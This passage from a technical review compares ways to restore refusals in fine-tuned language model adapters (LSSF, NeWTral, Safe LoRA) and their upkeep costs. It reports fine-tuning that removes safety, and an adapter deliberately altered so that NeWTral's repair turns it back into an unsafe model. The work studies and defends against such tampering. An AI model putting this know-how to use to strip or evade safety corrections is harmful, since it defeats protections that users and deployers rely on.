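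### LSSF: adding safety back

Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, leave the adapter's changes in place and add a correction to the fine-tuned model. They first train the aligned model on 500 harmful requests with harmful answers to make an unsafe copy. The aligned weights minus the unsafe ones give a "safety vector". Next, they run 128 harmful requests with refusals through the aligned model and find the strongest directions in its activations. P keeps only the part of the safety vector along those directions, and the repair is

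repaired model = fine-tuned model + α × P × (aligned model − unsafe copy)

where α sets the strength. RESTA is similar but adds the safety vector without filtering it first, including parts that interfere with other abilities.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to sort questions from Yahoo Answers by topic. Its accuracy was 63% after ordinary fine-tuning, 25% with RESTA and 64% with LSSF. LSSF also raised refusal rates on three sets of harmful requests from between 4% and 49% to at least 99%.

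The damage may be smaller than the low refusal rates before the repair suggest, because a model trained to sort questions may answer harmful requests with topic labels, like the one-letter answers described earlier. Refusal rates as high as 99% after the repair are a reason to test the model for over-refusal before using it.

### NeWTral: learning how to repair an adapter

Someone who downloads an adapter usually has neither its training data nor a safe version to compare it with. Arazzi and colleagues propose Neural Weight Translation (NeWTral), a separate network that takes the adapter's weights as input and outputs corrected ones. The network is trained on pairs of adapters, one trained on domain data alone and the other on the same data plus safety examples. It learns to predict the second adapter's weights from the first's.

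NeWTral combines two translators. A cautious one makes small changes and preserves expertise, but leaves more harmful behaviour. An aggressive one makes large changes and turns every adapter into much the same generic assistant, which cost an average of 23 points of accuracy when the researchers used it alone. A third network, the router, looks at simple statistics of each matrix and sets a number g between 0 and 1:

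corrected matrix = (1 − g) × cautious version + g × aggressive version

On average across the seven models, NeWTral lowered attack success from about 70% to 13% and kept about 88% of domain knowledge, as measured by how closely the answers resemble the unsafe adapter's, not by how many are correct. Accuracy fell by 3.7 points, about a point more than when the researchers mixed safety data into the training.

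The base models had only been pretrained, so the experiment shows that NeWTral can add refusals to a model but does not show that it can restore refusals an aligned model has lost. Repairing adapters for a chat model would first require training a translator on pairs made for that model.

NeWTral was less effective on third-party adapters. Across 14 downloaded from Hugging Face, it reduced coherent harmful answers from 49.2% to 34.9%. Twelve improved, including one for risky financial advice, whose rate fell from 63% to 16%, and the other two became slightly worse. Five of the 14 were made for chat models but tested on pretrained-only ones, so their results are weaker evidence about normal use.

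NeWTral also fails against a publisher who prepares for it. Arazzi and colleagues altered an adapter so that NeWTral's translation would turn it back into the unsafe version. After translation, the model answered 85.0% of harmful questions, compared with 2.5% with the unaltered adapter after translation.

### The dispute over a single safety subspace

Safe LoRA, CSULoRA and LSSF all assume that most of what makes a model safe lies in a subspace, a limited set of directions. Zhou and colleagues report that this subspace stays stable during fine-tuning and is separate from the model's general abilities. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues, however, call their own estimate a proxy that may be noisy or mixed up with other learning.

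Ponkshe and colleagues tested whether deleting certain directions from a fine-tuning update can remove what a model learned from harmful examples. They trained models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples, then deleted the part of the update that lay along the main directions of the weight change from alignment. Harmfulness and mathematical accuracy fell together, and accuracy fell faster than when they deleted random directions. They also compared the weight changes from mathematics, harmful and safety training. If safety had its own directions, the changes from safety and harmful training should have been the most similar pair, but they never were, and sometimes they were the least similar.

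Arazzi and colleagues add evidence that the necessary correction differs by field. For each of eight fields, they subtracted the unsafe adapter from its safe counterpart. They then compared the directions of these differences on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The average was 0.028, so the changes that make a medical adapter safe appear to have almost nothing in common with those that make a legal one safe.

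That number probably overstates the disagreement. An unsafe adapter and its safe counterpart had a similarity of only 0.207, even though they had learned from the same field data. Some of the difference must be due to chance, since LoRA starts from random numbers and may reach the same behaviour with different weights. Subtracting one adapter from the other doesn't remove this chance variation, which would pull the average towards zero even if all the corrections had a common part. Training several pairs for one field with different random seeds would show how large the effect is.

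The translator's results suggest that the corrections are at least partly related. When the researchers left a field out of its training, the attack success rate for that field, as scored by one judge model, rose by only 0.7 to 6.7 points. Corrected adapters also pushed activations in the same direction, the refusal direction described earlier. The push was 36.7 for plainly harmful prompts, 17.1 for harmful prompts with their words in reverse order, and 6.1 for harmless questions.

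A likely explanation is that refusals depend on a few directions in a model's activations, which many different weight changes can strengthen or weaken. If so, LSSF can restore refusals along a small set of directions even if those directions are not used only for safety. The two studies also did not test exactly the same subspace, because Zhou and colleagues chose their directions from activations on harmful prompts, while Ponkshe and colleagues took theirs from changes in the weights. The evidence against a subspace that serves only safety is strong. Corrections may still be useful, but there is good reason to expect them to affect other abilities.

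### What each method adds to maintenance

A new base model has different weights, so an organisation has to redo at least part of every method after an update.

| Method | Needed for each new base model | Who has to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-resistant training | A new round of protective training | Usually the developer of the base model |
| Filtering pretraining data | Pretraining on filtered data | The developer of the base model |
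| Mixing in safety data | The task data, the safety data and a new adapter | The organisation |
| SaLoRA and GuardSpace | Harmful prompts, new measurements of the model's activations and a new adapter | The organisation |
| Safe LoRA and CSULoRA | The new aligned and unaligned weights | The organisation |
| LSSF | 500 harmful examples, an unsafe copy of the model and 128 harmful requests with refusals | The organisation |
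| NeWTral | A new translator, trained on many pairs of adapters | Whoever publishes the translator |

Safe LoRA and CSULoRA add the least work for an organisation that has only a finished adapter. Neither method makes an old adapter fit a new model, so the organisation first has to retrain or convert the adapter. If the organisation still has the training data, mixing in safety examples adds almost nothing to the cost of retraining.

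An organisation that wants to protect its own safety variant with Safe LoRA or CSULoRA should first merge its safety adapter into the developer's aligned model, then subtract the unaligned weights to get V. The developer's aligned weights don't include the refusals that the adapter added, so without the merge V would leave them out. The organisation should repeat this for every new base.

To use LSSF, a school or ministry would have to store harmful answers and create a model that gives them, which would be awkward. With NeWTral, the translator's publisher does this work instead of the user. Arazzi and colleagues trained each translator on 64 pairs, or 128 adapters. They needed 7 to 17 minutes to train each adapter with ordinary methods on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which suggests roughly 15 to 37 GPU-hours for all 128, or $45 to $110 at the rental price assumed earlier. A publisher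 with many users can afford that, but an organisation with one adapter could retrain it for less. If nobody publishes a translator for the new base model, users have to wait or choose another method.

The recurring-cost formula given earlier must still include testing with any of these methods, because a correction that worked on the old base model may fail on the new one, as Safe LoRA did in the move from Gemma to Llama.
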